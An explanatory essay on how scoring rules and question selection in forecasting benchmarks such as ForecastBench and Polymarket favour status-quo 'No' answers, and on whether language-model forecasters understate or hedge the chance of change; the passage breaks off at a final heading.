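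When one forecaster is at least as good as another at every probability threshold for acting, all proper scoring rules give the same ranking. Otherwise the ranking can depend on the choice of rule. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) describes a case at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where forecasters adjust automated thunderstorm probabilities by hand. The adjusted forecasts were as good as the automated ones or better at most thresholds, but worse between 22% and 29%, because the forecasters had often kept probabilities just below 30% to match a separate storm outlook. An average over all thresholds does not show that this helped people who would act only at 30% or more and hurt those who would act at slightly less.

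### A precaution worth taking at 1%

A precaution that costs one hundredth as much as the damage it prevents is worth taking when the risk is above 1%. The Brier score puts only 1.5% of its weight on thresholds around that level, from 0.5% to 2%. The log score's total weight is infinite, so its share can be calculated only over a limited range of thresholds. Over the range from 0.1% to 99.9%, the share is 10% for the log score and still 1.5% for the Brier score.

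Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1, which someone could prevent by taking a precaution that costs 0.01. Someone who trusts a forecast of 2% takes the precaution and loses 0.01. Someone who trusts a status-quo forecast of zero does nothing and loses 0.02 on average, twice as much. Yet the expected Brier scores of the two forecasts, 0.0196 and 0.0200, differ by only 2%.

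A forecast of 48% when the true chance is 50% also adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. Someone with a threshold of 49% for taking the precaution would not act on this forecast, and would lose 0.50 on average instead of the 0.49 the precaution would have cost. The Brier score therefore gives the same weight to an error that doubles one person's costs as to an error that raises another's by 2%. The log score penalises a forecast of 0.1% when the true chance is 2% about 50 times as heavily as a forecast of 48% when the true chance is 50%.

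This does not make the Brier score wrong. The calculation assumes a harm of size 1 on every question, and both errors lead to a loss of 0.01 on that scale. If the harms really are equal, less is at stake on rare events, since someone who ignores a 5% risk loses only 0.05 on average. The low weight becomes a problem when the rare event would do much more harm than the common ones. For perfect foresight to be worth as much on an event with a 1% base rate as on a coin toss, the harm has to be about 25 times as large, and at a 0.1% base rate about 250 times. People often ask about rare events because they would be disastrous, but a benchmark that averages its questions equally does not account for how large the disaster would be.

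Medical researchers have raised a related objection. Assel and others argued in a 2017 paper, discussed by Flores and colleagues, that the Brier score counts thresholds no clinician would consider. If doctors would order a biopsy at somewhere between a 5% and a 20% risk of cancer, performance at a threshold of 70% is irrelevant to them. The same applies to a planner who would act on a 1% risk of catastrophe, because most of the average concerns decisions the planner will never face.

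### When "no" is good enough

Some precautions are not worth taking even though the event is possible, so a person who always says no may be giving good advice. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz disagree partly about this. Alexander's essay on heuristics that almost always work, which Mowshowitz quotes and answers in *Rock is Strong*, describes a security guard at a pillow shop who learns that every noise is the wind and stops checking. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander thinks a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it could replace him.

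Alexander worries more about how people choose experts. He imagines a queen whose island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. She punishes advisers who raise false alarms and promotes those who always say it is safe, until no one is left who studies the volcano. The volcano has a 61% chance of staying quiet for 500 years. Alexander suggests that false alarms are more common than missed disasters, so people who never raise an alarm look more accurate and get promoted. They also create false confidence, because someone who is 99.9% sure may become 99.999% sure after hearing several experts agree, even though the experts all used the same rule of thumb.

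Mowshowitz replies that the guard may be useful even if he never checks the noises, because his presence deters thieves, reassures employees and satisfies the insurance company. Mowshowitz also defends Alexander's doctor, who tells every patient that it is nothing. He estimates that she would see 160,000 patients in a career and miss three cancers, two of them treatable. That is one preventable death for every 80,000 patients, and the others avoid unnecessary tests and treatment. If a full set of tests costs more than 1/80,000 of the harm of such a death, sending a routine patient home is the right decision, even though the doctor's answer carries no information about the patient.

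The same reasoning applies to Alexander's weatherman, who never predicts a hurricane. Mowshowitz argues that the town may be right to let its ships sail if other forecasters' warnings mean only a 2% chance of a hurricane, but that a 20% chance would be different. He adds that the calculation changes completely if the hurricane stands for something that could kill everyone. A larger harm justifies acting at a lower probability, so ignoring a warning can be sensible when the harm is small and disastrous when it is large, even if the probability is the same.

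Alexander and Mowshowitz also disagree about scores. Alexander's futurist denies that any technology will change anything and ends up with the best Brier score. Mowshowitz thinks this would fail once someone kept score, because surprising changes do happen, such as the growth of cryptocurrency. Who is right depends on the base rate. If each change has a true chance of 0.1%, a single one erases the lead the futurist gains over 1,999 uneventful questions against a rival who forecasts the true chance, so he could stay ahead for a very long time. If the chance is 10%, a single change erases the lead from only 19. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone who dismisses a wide range of unusual ideas would really be right 99.9% of the time.

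In the volcano example, Mowshowitz blames the queen, who asked for warnings but rewarded silence. He suggests that she work out how often alarms should occur and become suspicious if many years pass without one. She would then not have to wait for an eruption to identify advisers who never raise an alarm.

### When the harm has no clear limit

The discussion so far has treated the size of the harm as known in advance. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader and author of *The Black Swan*, argues that it is not known in advance for wars, pandemics and market crashes, so a good record on yes-or-no questions about them is weak evidence of how well someone understands the danger.

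Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, compares the probability that harm exceeds some threshold K, multiplied by K, with the expected harm from all events above K. The expected harm is larger because each of those events does more harm than K, and the ratio between the two quantities depends on the distribution. For a normal distribution, the ratio is 1.14 when the chance of exceeding K is 1%, and 1.08 when it is 0.1%. But many harms have fat tails, meaning that extreme sizes are much more likely than under a normal distribution. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a size x is proportional to x^(−α), and the ratio is α/(α − 1) however high K is. For α = 1.16, which corresponds to the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, the ratio is 7.25.

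For example, suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills more than 1,000 people. Multiplying 1% by 1,000 gives 10 expected deaths, but if the death toll follows that Pareto distribution, the correct number is about 72. A precaution that seemed worth taking only above a 7.25% risk is therefore worth taking above 1%.

An event can become less likely while accounting for more of the expected harm. Taleb gives formulas for a harm with a fixed average and a lognormal distribution, which is skewed with a long upper tail. When the distribution's spread parameter σ is 1, the harm has a 31% chance of exceeding the average, and those cases account for 69% of the expected harm. When σ is 4, the chance is only 2.3%, but those cases account for 98%. A forecaster who always says that the harm will not exceed the average would then be right almost every time but would miss the cases that account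 for nearly all of the expected harm.

Taleb concludes from this that the Brier score misrepresents performance when tails are fat, and that a good binary record may sometimes be a "reverse indicator" of real-world results. The mathematics supports the first claim if "performance" means limiting harm. The second claim needs more evidence. Knowing an event's probability is not enough to know its expected harm, but it does not follow that people who estimate probability well estimate harm badly.

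In a later paper, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called the research on superforecasters a "masquerade". Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led that research, replied with two colleagues in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) that it was never meant to estimate extreme risks. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, had sponsored forecasting tournaments to improve analysts' answers to short-range questions, and the organisers chose questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes. On more than 400 of these questions over four years, the winning programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

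Tetlock and colleagues argue that being better at telling real threats from other cases helps a government whatever threshold it chooses. In their illustration, a typical superforecaster who catches half of all real threats raises a false alarm on 16% of the other cases, while an ordinary forecaster who catches half raises one on 31%. They also argue that people who favour precaution can't avoid using probabilities. If nobody judged which risks were too unlikely to worry about, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

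They also concede that they expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can handle extreme risks. They accept that, for such risks, researchers would need other scoring rules, such as the log score, and forecasts of the whole range of outcomes.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, deny that the two approaches complement each other. They write P_K for the probability of exceeding K, and the expected harm from events above K as

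K·P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with x running from K to infinity.

The first term is the simple product, and the second can be much larger. They also ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference in practice. It would matter only to someone whose threshold lies between those two numbers. Tetlock and colleagues give a stronger example, in which a president learns in autumn 2019 that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 has risen from 1% to 10%. That would change every decision with a threshold in between, which could include many precautions against a pandemic.

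The formula also suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Each P_x is the probability of a "yes" to the question of whether the harm will exceed x, so someone who knew the correct probability for every x would know the expected harm exactly. But much of the expected harm comes from disasters too rare for any tournament to test. In the Pareto example, where the chance of more than 1,000 deaths is 1%, about 48% of the expected deaths come from disasters that kill more than 100,000. The chance of such a disaster is about 1 in 21,000. By the earlier sample-size formula, a tournament would need about 330,000 independent questions at that probability to reliably distinguish an honest forecaster from one who says zero.

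For pandemics and wars, Taleb and colleagues think the tail is fatter still, with α below 1. The average harm is then infinite in theory, and the threshold for any precaution that would prevent it falls to zero. Taken literally, this would justify spending any amount to reduce any such risk, which is the result Tetlock and colleagues warn about. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the actual average is finite, but it depends heavily on how likely the largest disasters are. A government choosing between precautions still has to estimate those probabilities, and success on questions with a 10% to 90% chance does not show that anyone can estimate much smaller ones.

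## How does the choice of questions favour the answer No?

Whether a record covers small probabilities depends on which questions the organisers chose. On many platforms, most answers are No. Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events, reports that 73.3% of its resolved markets ended in No. In April 2026 Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, released a trading bot based on this figure. The bot, named Nothing Ever Happens, buys No on non-sports markets without trying to predict anything. Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* reports that the bot has been losing money but does not give the amount.

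A No contract pays $1 if the event does not happen. If the contract costs c and the chance of No is q, the buyer's average profit is q − c, which is zero when the price in dollars equals the chance of No. A buyer who pays $0.75 and is right 73.3% of the time gains $0.25 on each win and loses $0.75 on each loss, for an average loss of 1.7 cents per contract.

Crispin told the bot to pay at most $0.65 for a No contract. That is below $0.733, the average payout across all markets, but the bot buys only the cheaper contracts, which are usually cheap because traders think Yes is fairly likely. Suppose half of all markets have a 95% chance of No, the other half have a 51.6% chance, and prices match these chances. The average is still 73.3%, but the bot buys only in the second half, where it is right 51.6% of the time and breaks even before costs. It makes money only where traders overestimate the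 chance of Yes.

Polymarket also lets people bet that none of a list of unlikely events will happen. The "Nothing" bet on the 2026 list traded at 56%. If a list held ten independent and equally likely events, that price would correspond to a chance of about 5.6% for each. "Nothing" lost on two other lists, one of them after US military action.

Forecasters on a benchmark can say No without buying it at a market price, but the Brier score still limits what they can gain from it. On Polymarket's mix of questions, forecasting 0% every time is 73.3% accurate and has a Brier score of 0.267, which is worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Forecasting the base rate of 26.7% on every question scores 0.196. Always forecasting 0% beats always forecasting 50% only when the base rate is below 25%, so on a mix like this one the easy way to gain is to know the base rate.

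Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compare six language models with that constant forecast. They sampled 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On the more recent half, a constant forecast at the observed share of Yes scored 0.216, and one of the six models did significantly worse.

### One event, several markets

A question can resolve No even when something has changed. If four candidates run for an office and each has a separate market, three of the markets resolve No even if the incumbent loses. Numerical questions work similarly. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a Polymarket page on what price Bitcoin would reach in May 2026, with separate yes-or-no bets on levels from under $30,000 to over $150,000.

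*Hindcast* (2026), a benchmark that replays old prediction markets, started from 7,913 yes-or-no Polymarket markets on 1,916 events, about four per event. If exactly one market per event ended in Yes, 24% of the markets would end that way, which is close to Polymarket's actual Yes rate of 26.7%. Not every event has exactly one Yes, but the calculation suggests that much of the 73% No rate could come from how the site divides events into questions.

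Some researchers rebalance the answers so that a constant guess no longer scores well. Hindcast did this for its final set of 216 markets. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether forecasters can predict, from a language model's training data, that the model will develop a particular fault. The fault appeared in about 22% of cases, so always predicting No was about 78% accurate. The researchers therefore built a second test set with equal numbers of each outcome.

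Rebalancing, however, changes the correct probabilities. If organisers resample a set with 26.7% Yes answers until half are Yes, they over-represent events that happened. In the new set, events with a true chance of 10% happen 23% of the time, and those with a true chance of 2% happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who gives the true chances then looks too reluctant to predict change. Comparing each forecaster with a constant base-rate forecast, as Li and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

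### How ForecastBench chooses questions

ForecastBench's organisers publish 500 questions every two weeks. In Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the organisers describe two kinds, with 250 of each per round:

- Market questions come from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.
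- Dataset questions come from templates that the organisers fill in from five regularly updated sources. These are ACLED (conflict and protest), DBnomics (French weather), FRED (economic statistics), Yahoo Finance (share prices) and Wikipedia.

Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from seven days to ten years ahead. The organisers average the scores for the two kinds of question separately and give the averages equal weight. By August 2026, 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions from the superforecasters' 2024 round counted towards their score, so each market question carried about nine times as much weight as each dataset question.

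Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always saying 50% gives 50. The paper describes the index as strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. That is true for any given set of outcomes, but not always for expected scores. On 50 independent questions that each have a 2% chance of Yes, "always No" has an expected index of 89.0 and an honest forecast of 2% has 88.4, because the square root magnifies differences near a perfect score. With hundreds of mixed questions, this distortion becomes very small.

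Paleka and colleagues list the templates for dataset questions. The table shows how each would resolve if the quantity stayed exactly the same.

| Source | Question | Answer if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED | More events of a given type in 30 days than the 30-day average over the past 360 days? | No, if the count is at its average |
| ACLED | More than ten times one plus that average? | No |
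| DBnomics | Higher temperature at a French weather station? | No |
| FRED | Has an economic series increased? | No |
| Yahoo Finance | Higher share price? | No |
| Wikipedia | Will a vaccine for a given disease exist? | No |
| Wikipedia | Chess rating at least 1% higher? | No |
| Wikipedia | Chess ranking as high or higher? | Yes |
| Wikipedia | Does a swimmer still hold a world record? | Yes |

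Always predicting No differs from always predicting no change, because a status-quo forecaster answers Yes to the questions in the last two rows. Among the other rows, No has little built-in advantage on the share-price question, since a price almost never stays exactly the same, but it has more on the chess question, where a player rated 2,489 has to gain 25 points for a Yes.

### Half the question bank comes from one conflict database

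Paleka and colleagues point out that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench's 2024 question bank came from ACLED. ACLED's share of the questions in the tests is much smaller, because Karger and colleagues draw an equal number from each source where they can. With five data sources, ACLED would supply about 50 of the 250 dataset questions in a round. If each source has a similar number of resolved forecasts, ACLED questions would account for about a tenth of the overall score.

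Both conflict templates favour No. Suppose a country had no riots in ten of the past twelve 30-day periods, and six and twelve riots in the other two. The average is 1.5, and only those two periods were above it. Violence often comes in bursts, which raise the average above the level of a typical month. For a Yes, the tenfold template requires more than 10 × (1 + 1.5) = 25 riots, over twice as many as in the worst period. A country with no riots in the past year would still need at least 11.

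Kevin Murphy checked the answers to a sample of 40 conflict questions from October and November 2025. The answer was Yes for 5 of the 20 questions on whether the count would exceed its average and for none of the 20 on whether it would rise tenfold, which is 12.5% overall. He notes that answering No to all of them is a strong baseline. The table gives the scores that follow from these results.

| Forecast on the 40 conflict questions | Brier score | Brier Index |
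|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50.0 |
| Always 0% | 0.125 | 64.6 |
| 25% on the first template, 0% on the second | 0.094 | 69.4 |

The last row uses hindsight, and 40 questions from two rounds is a small sample. Zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

Murphy also tested a baseline that uses no language model. It copies the market price on market questions and gives the base rate for each template on dataset questions. Its Brier Index was 81.5 on market questions, 58.3 on dataset questions and 69.9 overall, and only one of the four AI systems he compared with it was significantly better overall. So base rates improve the score much less across all dataset questions than on the conflict questions, because many of the other dataset questions are about as likely to resolve Yes as No.

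### From a possible question to a resolved one

People write and trade market questions on subjects that interest them. Sports made up 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions in ForecastBench's bank, and Paleka and colleagues also find that prediction markets have too many questions about American politics and economics. On other subjects, people often ask about dramatic changes, such as an invasion or a Mars landing, and the answer is usually No. Nobody has measured how much this raises the overall share of No answers.

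Question writers also choose the threshold. On 28 September 2025, ForecastBench asked whether US health authorities would report at least 10,000 human cases of H5 bird flu before January. If the threshold had been one more case, Yes would have been far more likely but less newsworthy. The choice of threshold can favour either answer, but it favours No when writers choose a level that would be news if it were reached.

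Some researchers then keep only popular questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors by language models, used the 568 Metaculus questions that resolved from 2019 to 2025 with a clear answer and at least 20 forecasters. On Manifold, more than half of the questions that resolved each month in late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. Paleka and colleagues find that popularity filters remove many reasonable questions, especially ones that resolve quickly. Removing quick questions partly offsets the advantage they have at the next stage.

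#### Short questions resolve first

For an event with a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of a Yes depends heavily on the deadline, as the table shows for ForecastBench's eight forecasting periods.

| Deadline | Chance of Yes |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.2% |
| 30 days | 0.9% |
| 90 days | 2.6% |
| 180 days | 5.1% |
| 1 year | 10% |
| 3 years | 27% |
| 5 years | 41% |
| 10 years | 65% |

At first, a new benchmark can grade only its shortest-term forecasts. ForecastBench's first forecasts were submitted by 21 July 2024, so the three-year ones resolve in July 2027 and the ten-year ones in 2034. New systems appear on a preliminary leaderboard once 225 dataset questions have resolved, about ten days after submission according to the Forecasting Research Institute. By then, only the seven-day forecasts can have resolved. Systems join the main leaderboard after 50 days, when the 30-day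 forecasts have also resolved.

Good Judgment also complains, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, that the resolved questions lean towards short periods and towards questions drawn from datasets. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the dates support its point about short periods. A short period favours No mainly on questions about whether something will happen by a deadline, and matters much less on questions about whether a share price will be higher.

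Some market questions have even later deadlines. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, found one in ForecastBench that runs until 31 December 2050. In the original design, Karger and colleagues scored unresolved market questions against the platform's latest crowd forecast. Until such a question resolves, the score measures how closely a forecaster agrees with the crowd, so a forecaster who correctly expects a disaster gets no credit for being right.

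#### Questions that are nearly settled

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If those prices are right, a forecaster who rounds each of them to 0 or 1 worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.05² = 0.0025 per question. These questions therefore do little to separate careful forecasts from status-quo ones. The figure combines prices near 0 with prices near 1, so it does not show how many of these questions were likely to resolve No.

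#### Ambiguous questions

Organisers also remove questions without a clear answer. Karger and colleagues used a language model to filter out low-quality questions, which removed only 33 of 6,435, nearly all from Manifold. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) dropped a market on which AI model would be "top-ranked" on 30 April 2026, because the rules did not name a ranking. It also left out all markets on what public figures would say, because language models had done much worse on them. That exclusion makes the models look better whether the answers are mostly Yes or mostly No.

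Removing ambiguous questions probably favours No, although none of these studies measured which answer it favours. If nothing happens before the deadline, there is little to argue about. Disputes are more likely when something did happen but it is unclear whether it counts, for example whether a border clash was an invasion.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

Waiting for answers is slow, so many researchers test models on past questions and try to withhold later information from the models. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (October 2026) is one example. Testing on past questions can favour the answer Yes.

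Paleka and colleagues examined one dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The answer has to be Yes, because nobody could have confirmed a No before 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another dataset were trivial for the same reason. An early answer can also be No. Someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could work out that she had died if told that the answer was known by 2025, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

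Early resolution and short deadlines can affect the same test. Take 100 questions with a 30-day deadline and 100 with a ten-year deadline, all about separate events with a 10% chance per year. After one year, all the short questions have resolved, with about one Yes. About ten of the long ones have resolved, all Yes. The resolved set is 10% Yes, while the full 200 will eventually be 33% Yes. The resolved set favours a status-quo forecaster because 90% of its answers are No, but a forecaster could infer a Yes from a long deadline. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

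Questions written afterwards from news reports are more likely to resolve Yes, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found a question in one such dataset on whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Any sensible forecaster would have said No, but the answer was Yes. They estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgment subjective. A forecaster who relies on base rates does extremely badly on this dataset.

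A model can guess many of the answers from the wording alone. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on these questions, without any news articles. It reached up to 80% accuracy on four-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%. When they regenerated the questions with newer models and better instructions, it still reached 55%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, balanced so that guessing gets 50%, it reached only 55% and 59%.

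Questions drawn from the news can also miss changes. A company that closed in early 2025 gets little coverage afterwards, so few people will write a question about its revenue later that year. Someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked that question, and the correct answer, zero, would have been a large departure from the status quo.

### What the difficulty adjustment corrects

Since forecasters join ForecastBench at different times, they answer different questions, and some get an easier set. On market questions, the organisers correct for this by subtracting the market's own Brier score. If m is the market price on the day the forecast is due, the adjusted score is

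(p − y)² − (m − y)².

Lower scores are still better, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Suppose a status-quo forecaster says 0% on events with a true chance of 2%, which the market prices correctly. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0200 and the market's is 0.0196, so the adjusted score is 0.0004. A second forecaster scores 0.18 on harder questions, where the market scores 0.20, so its adjusted score is −0.02. The second forecaster therefore ranks ahead on adjusted scores, despite having a much worse raw score.

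For dataset questions, which have no market price, the organisers model each Brier score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. A question counts as hard if forecasters do worse on it than their other results suggest. According to Dominus, scores adjusted this way had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill in the organisers' simulations, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores.

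The correction is imperfect. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rises, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds as much. A forecaster who answers many questions on which the market has a high Brier score therefore gets a small advantage. On the superforecasters' questions the effect was only 0.0006, compared with their lead of 0.0173 over the market.

The published index also changes when the pool of questions changes. The organisers calculate it by adding the market's average Brier score back to the adjusted score and converting the result. That average rose by 36.9% between April and August 2026 as harder questions entered the pool. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and had not changed.

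The adjustment subtracts the same amount from every forecaster's score on a given question, so it cannot change the order of two forecasters who answered the same questions. It also does not give rare events more weight. If an event the market put at 5% happens, a forecaster who said 0% has a Brier score of 1 and an adjusted score of 0.0975, because the market also gave the event a low probability. Over 57 questions, that error adds 0.0175 to the raw average but only 0.0017 to the adjusted one. A forecaster who said 30% gets an adjusted score of −0.41, so giving the event a higher probability than the market did still improves the score considerably when the event occurs.

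When no event occurs, the adjustment can't show that the market's probabilities were too low. Suppose the market probability is 2% on a group of questions where the true chance is 4%, and none of the events occurs. A forecaster who correctly gives 4% scores +0.0012 per question and looks worse than the market, while one who gives 0% scores −0.0004 and looks better.

### Why catastrophes are almost absent

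A catastrophe appears as a Yes only if someone wrote a question about it, enough people traded on it, the deadline was near enough for the question to have resolved, and the event happened in time. The organisers of the intelligence tournaments that made superforecasters' reputations avoided very unlikely events from the start. Karger and colleagues select heavily traded markets, but traders have little reason to buy Yes on human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. A near deadline also makes a Yes less likely.

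By August 2026, the AI systems with the longest records on ForecastBench had forecasts on up to 3,076 resolved market questions. Suppose 1% of these, or 31, concerned separate catastrophes, each with a 0.5% chance of occurring before its deadline. The expected number of catastrophes would be about 0.15, and there would be an 86% chance of none. If none occurred, all 31 questions would resolve No, and a forecaster who said 0% would score better on them than one who said 0.5%.

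## Do AI forecasters lean on the status quo?

Current language models do more than answer No or repeat a base rate, but few researchers have tested directly whether they expect too little change. The closest test on real events is by Li and colleagues, who compared six models with a constant forecast, which gives every question the same probability. Each model gave a probability after seeing only the text of a Polymarket question, without news or a market price. The table shows Brier scores on about 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards. Judging from the constant forecast's score, about 32% of the questions resolved Yes.

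| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 |
| Constant forecast at the base rate | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Always 0% | 0.316 |

The four Claude models beat the constant forecast by 0.024 to 0.033, or 11% to 15%. The larger Qwen model did not differ significantly from the constant forecast, and the smaller one was significantly worse. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did significantly worse than Opus 4.1. Three of the Claude models have training data that may extend past the end of June 2025, so it could include some of the answers. Opus 4.1 has the earliest cutoff of the four, March 2025, and scored best, so leaked answers do not explain the overall result.

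These scores rule out a model that simply answers No to every question, but a model could still understate every chance of change. Suppose half the questions have a 60% chance of Yes and half have a 4% chance. A forecaster who knows these chances but reports half of each, 30% and 2%, has an expected score of 0.184, about the same as the best model in the table.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether calling an option the status quo makes a model favour it. Models considered 32 everyday decisions between two options and gave the probability that one was better for the person concerned. Some prompts described one option as the status quo or an already selected default, and said that it had been chosen at random and that switching cost nothing. In other prompts, an independent adviser who knew the person's circumstances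 recommended one option. Jhang measured how far the probability moved when the label switched from one option to the other.

None of the preregistered tests confirmed an effect of the status-quo or default label, while the adviser's recommendation moved the probability by more than 5 percentage points in all six model configurations. Jhang notes that this does not prove the labels have no effect. One earlier study found that models preferred change on average, and another found that they preferred the status quo. The labels in this experiment were random, so they gave no reason to expect the status quo to continue, whereas a forecaster can infer a good deal about next month from the present state of a war or a law.

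### An instruction to favour the status quo

Some AI forecasters lean on the status quo because their designers tell them to. In the published prompt for its own bots, Metaculus asks the model to write down, before answering, how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, a scenario that leads to No, and one that leads to Yes. Metaculus also tells the model to remember that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. Wilson and Bash included the same sentence in their write-up of the early 2025 contest, and Metaculus used the prompt for 65 bots in spring 2026.

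Bots with this prompt came first in early 2025 and second the next quarter, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. These rankings do not show whether the sentence helped, because the bots also differed from their competitors in the model and news they used.

Wilson tested the prompt against alternatives in Metaculus' *Analysis of automated prompt engineering for forecasting*. A program repeatedly rewrote the prompt, using 112 questions to choose the best versions and another 230 to test them. On the test questions, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0, and the highest possible score is 38.8.

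| Model | Prompt with the status-quo sentence | Best rewritten prompt | Second-best rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 | 0.40 | 11.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 | 21.53 | 19.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 | 16.28 | 18.11 |

The 90% margins of error range from about 4 to 8 points, so only the largest differences are clear. The rewritten prompts changed much more than one sentence, and nobody tested the same prompt with and without that sentence. Wilson also scored forecasts against the Metaculus community's probabilities instead of the outcomes. If the community expects too little change, a prompt that produces the same error gets a good score.

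*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 ForecastBench questions. The nearest thing to a controlled test of whether AI forecasters lean on the status quo is its base-rate prompt, which told the model to start from how often similar events had happened and then adjust for the particular case. The prompt lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8% and improved the Brier score by 0.011, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Only two prompts had significant effects, and both made forecasts worse. One asked for Bayesian reasoning (a formal method of updating a probability on new evidence) and worsened the score by 0.030.

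### Pressures towards forecasting change

News can push a model away from the status quo. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets from before each question's date. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, one model answered No with 85% confidence, citing precedent. Given headlines suggesting that tariffs were likely to reach 150%, it answered Yes with 65% confidence and was wrong. Another model, given news of record highs, changed a correct No to a wrong Yes on whether the S&P 500 would pass 6,050.

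Karkar and Chopra do not count how often this happened, and one of their examples goes from Yes to No. News lowered the four models' average accuracy from 64% to 62%, although GPT-5's accuracy rose from 63% to 66%. Because news reports cover change more than continuity, a model that reads them uncritically is likely to overestimate the chance of change.

Models also tend to hedge towards 50%. The median forecast in Schoenegger and colleagues' tests was close to 50%, although many of the questions were about share prices and temperatures, where a forecast near 50% can be right. Li and colleagues found that different models' errors were more correlated on newer questions (0.62) than on older ones (0.42), and suggest that the Claude models converge on the same hedged forecasts.

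*AIA Forecaster*, a technical report from the AI lab of the investment firm Bridgewater, describes hedging by OpenAI's o3 model. One question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, from which the model estimated a chance above 99% that it would survive any given week. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The report identifies training on human ratings of answers as a likely cause of hedging.

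Hedging raises low probabilities, so on rare events it has the opposite effect to a status-quo habit. It can also make a status-quo forecaster look better by comparison. For an event with a 2% chance, a model that forecasts 5% gets a worse Brier score, on average, than a forecaster who always predicts 0%.

#### Pushing forecasts towards 0 and 1

Designers can correct hedging by extremising, which means moving every forecast further from 50%. AIA Forecaster replaces a probability p with

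pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a = √3, a value its designers took from earlier theoretical work. Any a above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Superforecasters' median forecasts would also have benefited, with a best value for a of 1.72, so hedging is not peculiar to AI.

The largest improvements came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, but the formula changes small probabilities by a much larger factor:

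| Forecast before | Forecast after | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 8.3% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.6 |
| 5% | 0.61% | 8.2 |
| 2% | 0.12% | 17 |
| 1% | 0.035% | 29 |

If the model hedged a 2% chance up to 5%, the correction brings the forecast closer to the truth. But if 2% was already right, the correction turns a good forecast into nearly a status-quo forecast. The average score would hardly reflect this error, because cutting a correct 2% to 0.12% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00035. If this happened on a tenth of the questions, it would cancel about half a percent of the overall improvement.

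### Does training on a scoring rule push forecasts towards the base rate?

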